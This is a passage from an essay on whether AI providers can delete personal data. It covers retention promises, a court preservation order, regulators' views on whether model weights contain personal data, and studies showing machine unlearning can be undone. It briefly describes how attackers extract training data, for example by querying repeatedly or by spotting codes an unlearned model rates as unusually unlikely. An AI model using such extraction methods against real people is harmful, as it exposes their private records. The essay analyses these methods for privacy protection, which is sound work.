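If the nurse deletes the conversation, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to remove it from their systems within 30 days. OpenAI exempts copies that it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and its *US privacy policy* (2026) links this exemption to users who allow training. The user can no longer delete such a copy because nothing connects it to them, although the text might still identify Mrs Lind.

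Courts can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT data. VentureBeat reported that the company began keeping deleted and temporary chats in the middle of that month but did not tell users until 5 June. OpenAI therefore could not keep its 30-day deletion promise to people who deleted chats that summer. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order stopped applying to it on 26 September, but the newspaper still wanted it to keep some data from April to September. By November the newspaper was also demanding 20 million private conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

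A provider that wants to claim that context data disappears would need to list every place a copy can exist, including caches, logs, backups, memory notes, reviewers' queues and outside tools, and the longest time it can stay in each. An auditor could then submit an invented record containing a random code, delete it, wait for the stated period and search every store for the code. Encryption keys held by the customer would give stronger evidence, because a customer who destroys the only key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including any the provider has forgotten. Destroying the key doesn't protect text that a reviewer or another tool has already received in readable form.

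### "The model itself contains no personal data"

Some people who say that a model's weights contain no personal data mean that numbers in a weight file cannot be personal data, which a legal argument could establish. Others mean that nobody can in practice extract personal data from the particular model, which only tests could establish.

In the July 2024 discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that the numerical relationships between tokens stored in a model carry no information about an identifiable person. On this view, keeping a model on a server does not count as processing personal data, even if developers trained it on such data. Mrs Lind could demand access or corrections to what a system receives and writes about her, but not changes to the model. The clinic would still need a legal basis for training on her record.

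The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It held that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities must assess each one individually. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it must be insignificant. So must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both tests take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

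The Board's approach fits the experiments better. The argument from tokens would also imply that a compressed patient archive is anonymous, since the file contains no readable names, and nobody would accept that. Zhang and Mireshghallah extracted former Enron employees' email addresses from DeepSeek-V3.1, and it makes little practical difference to those people whether the model stored their addresses as text or as numbers.

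Hamburg's view has some merit, though. Unpacking an archive restores every record, whereas most training texts leave too little individual trace in a model for anyone to recover them, and what a model does produce may be invented. These differences support examining models one at a time, as the Board requires, but not exempting all of them.

The Board did not put a number on "insignificant", and doing so would be hard. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives Mrs Lind's code in 1% of attempts. An attacker who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing the code at least once. But if every other answer is a different wrong code, the attacker can't tell which one is right without trying them at the pharmacy. The same rate could therefore be harmless if the pharmacist gets suspicious after three wrong codes, but serious if a machine allows unlimited attempts.

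Further training can also change a model's status. DeepSeek-V3.1 revealed more of these addresses after reinforcement learning on unrelated questions, so the clinic can learn little about the next version by testing the current one. Cheaper attacks may change a model's status too, by widening the range of means that people are "reasonably likely" to use.

Anonymity is easier to judge for adapters and cartridges made from particular documents. The Board says that a model designed to provide personal data about people in its training set is not anonymous. An adapter built so a model can answer questions about Mrs Lind's record would presumably fall under this rule, however small the file is.

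Courts in copyright cases have disagreed about whether a model contains its training data. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled in favour of GEMA, a German music rights society, that OpenAI's models contained memorized song lyrics and that this was a form of copying. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. Neither court decided what counts as personal data, and the cases involved different laws, models and evidence. But the Munich ruling shows that a court can consider what a model is able to reproduce, even though its weights are only numbers.

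Germany's data protection authorities issued joint guidance on retrieval systems in October 2025. In their view, adding retrieval does not fix the problems of an unlawfully trained model. Mrs Lind's record in the clinic's database is also personal data. The clinic is therefore responsible for the database, and may also have to ask what is in the model that reads it.

Providers' public statements mostly describe precautions. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* says that the company works to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible" and trains its models to refuse requests for private information about real people. Both measures probably reduce harm, but neither shows that the weights are free of personal data, since a refusal shows only how a model responds to a direct request.

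The Board asks for documentation of how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, and for tests against known attacks, including membership inference and the reproduction of training text. These tests are weak evidence unless the developer runs them on the exact version it releases and compares the results with those from a model that never saw the records. A differential privacy guarantee would be stronger evidence, provided that its epsilon is small and it covers all the data about any one person. A clinic that meets the premises of the fixed-weights argument needs none of this to claim only that its own conversations added no personal data to the model.

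### "Data kept in context can be deleted, while data in weights cannot"

The difference is real but smaller than claimed. The claim holds only if the operator of a database can find and remove every copy of a document, and nobody can remove a document's influence from a trained model.

A retrieval system usually splits each document into passages and computes an embedding for each one, so that it can find passages by meaning. Deleting Mrs Lind's file may leave its passages and embeddings in the index, where the model can still reach them. Even after a customer deletes search indexes and related objects, OpenAI keeps them on its servers for 30 days. If the customer never deletes them, OpenAI keeps them indefinitely.

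Copies of the content are harder to find than copies of the file. The assistant may have saved a note that Mrs Lind collects diabetes tablets, or quoted her record in a letter that is now in her husband's file. A search for the document's name would find neither. But once the clinic has removed all the copies, the model has no more access to the record than if it had never been there.

Removing a record from weights is possible too. The surest way is to delete the model and train a new one without the record. Retraining a large model for one patient's request would be far too expensive, but retraining a small adapter might not be. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed reducing the amount of retraining by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining the models' predictions. If the clinic divided 10,000 patients into 50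 equal groups and trained one adapter per group, removing Mrs Lind would mean retraining only her group's adapter on the other 199 patients. But each adapter would learn from only a fiftieth of the data, so the letters might get worse.

Most researchers working on large models look for a shortcut called approximate unlearning. The simplest version reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text. It is hard to know when to stop. A model that never saw Mrs Lind's record should rank her code around 5,000th among the 10,000 possibilities. Too little unlearning leaves the code near the top, while too much can push it to the very bottom, where an attacker who knows about the deletion can find it by looking for the code that the model rates as unusually unlikely.

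The right comparison is therefore a model trained without the record from the start. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *MUSE*, a test of eight unlearning methods on news articles and books. Most methods made the models reproduce less of the unwanted text, but only one avoided severely leaking whether the text had been in the training data. Many also damaged the model's general abilities, and they performed badly on repeated deletion requests, which a clinic would get one at a time for years.

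Unlearned information may also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned models to four bits each, a common way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards, probably because such methods change the weights only a little and rounding can undo small changes. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the dangerous knowledge that one leading method was supposed to have removed.

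These 2024 studies suggest that approximate unlearning often hid information that was still in the weights, though newer methods may well do better. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, resisted long fine-tuning on material they had never learned. Keeping a record out of the weights therefore seems much more reliable than removing it later.

Hiding information can still be worthwhile. According to OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, people can ask the company to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs. If ChatGPT stops including Mrs Lind's address in its answers, most people who might have seen it won't. But filtering answers doesn't change the weights, and it works only where the provider controls the answers. Neither filtering nor retraining would affect copies of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

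Differential privacy limits a record's influence during training, before anyone asks to delete the record. If the clinic trained with an epsilon of 0.1 for each patient, one could argue that the model holds almost nothing from any one patient's record to delete, although the law may not accept this as erasure. At the more common epsilon of 8, the guarantee is too weak to support that argument.

To support a promise to delete a record from a database, a provider would have to show that the record is gone from the files, index, saved notes and backups, and that the system no longer finds it under any description. To support a promise to delete it from the weights, the provider would have to compare the changed model with one trained without the record, and repeat the comparison after rounding the weights and after further fine-tuning. It would also have to account for every older version of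 the model still in use.
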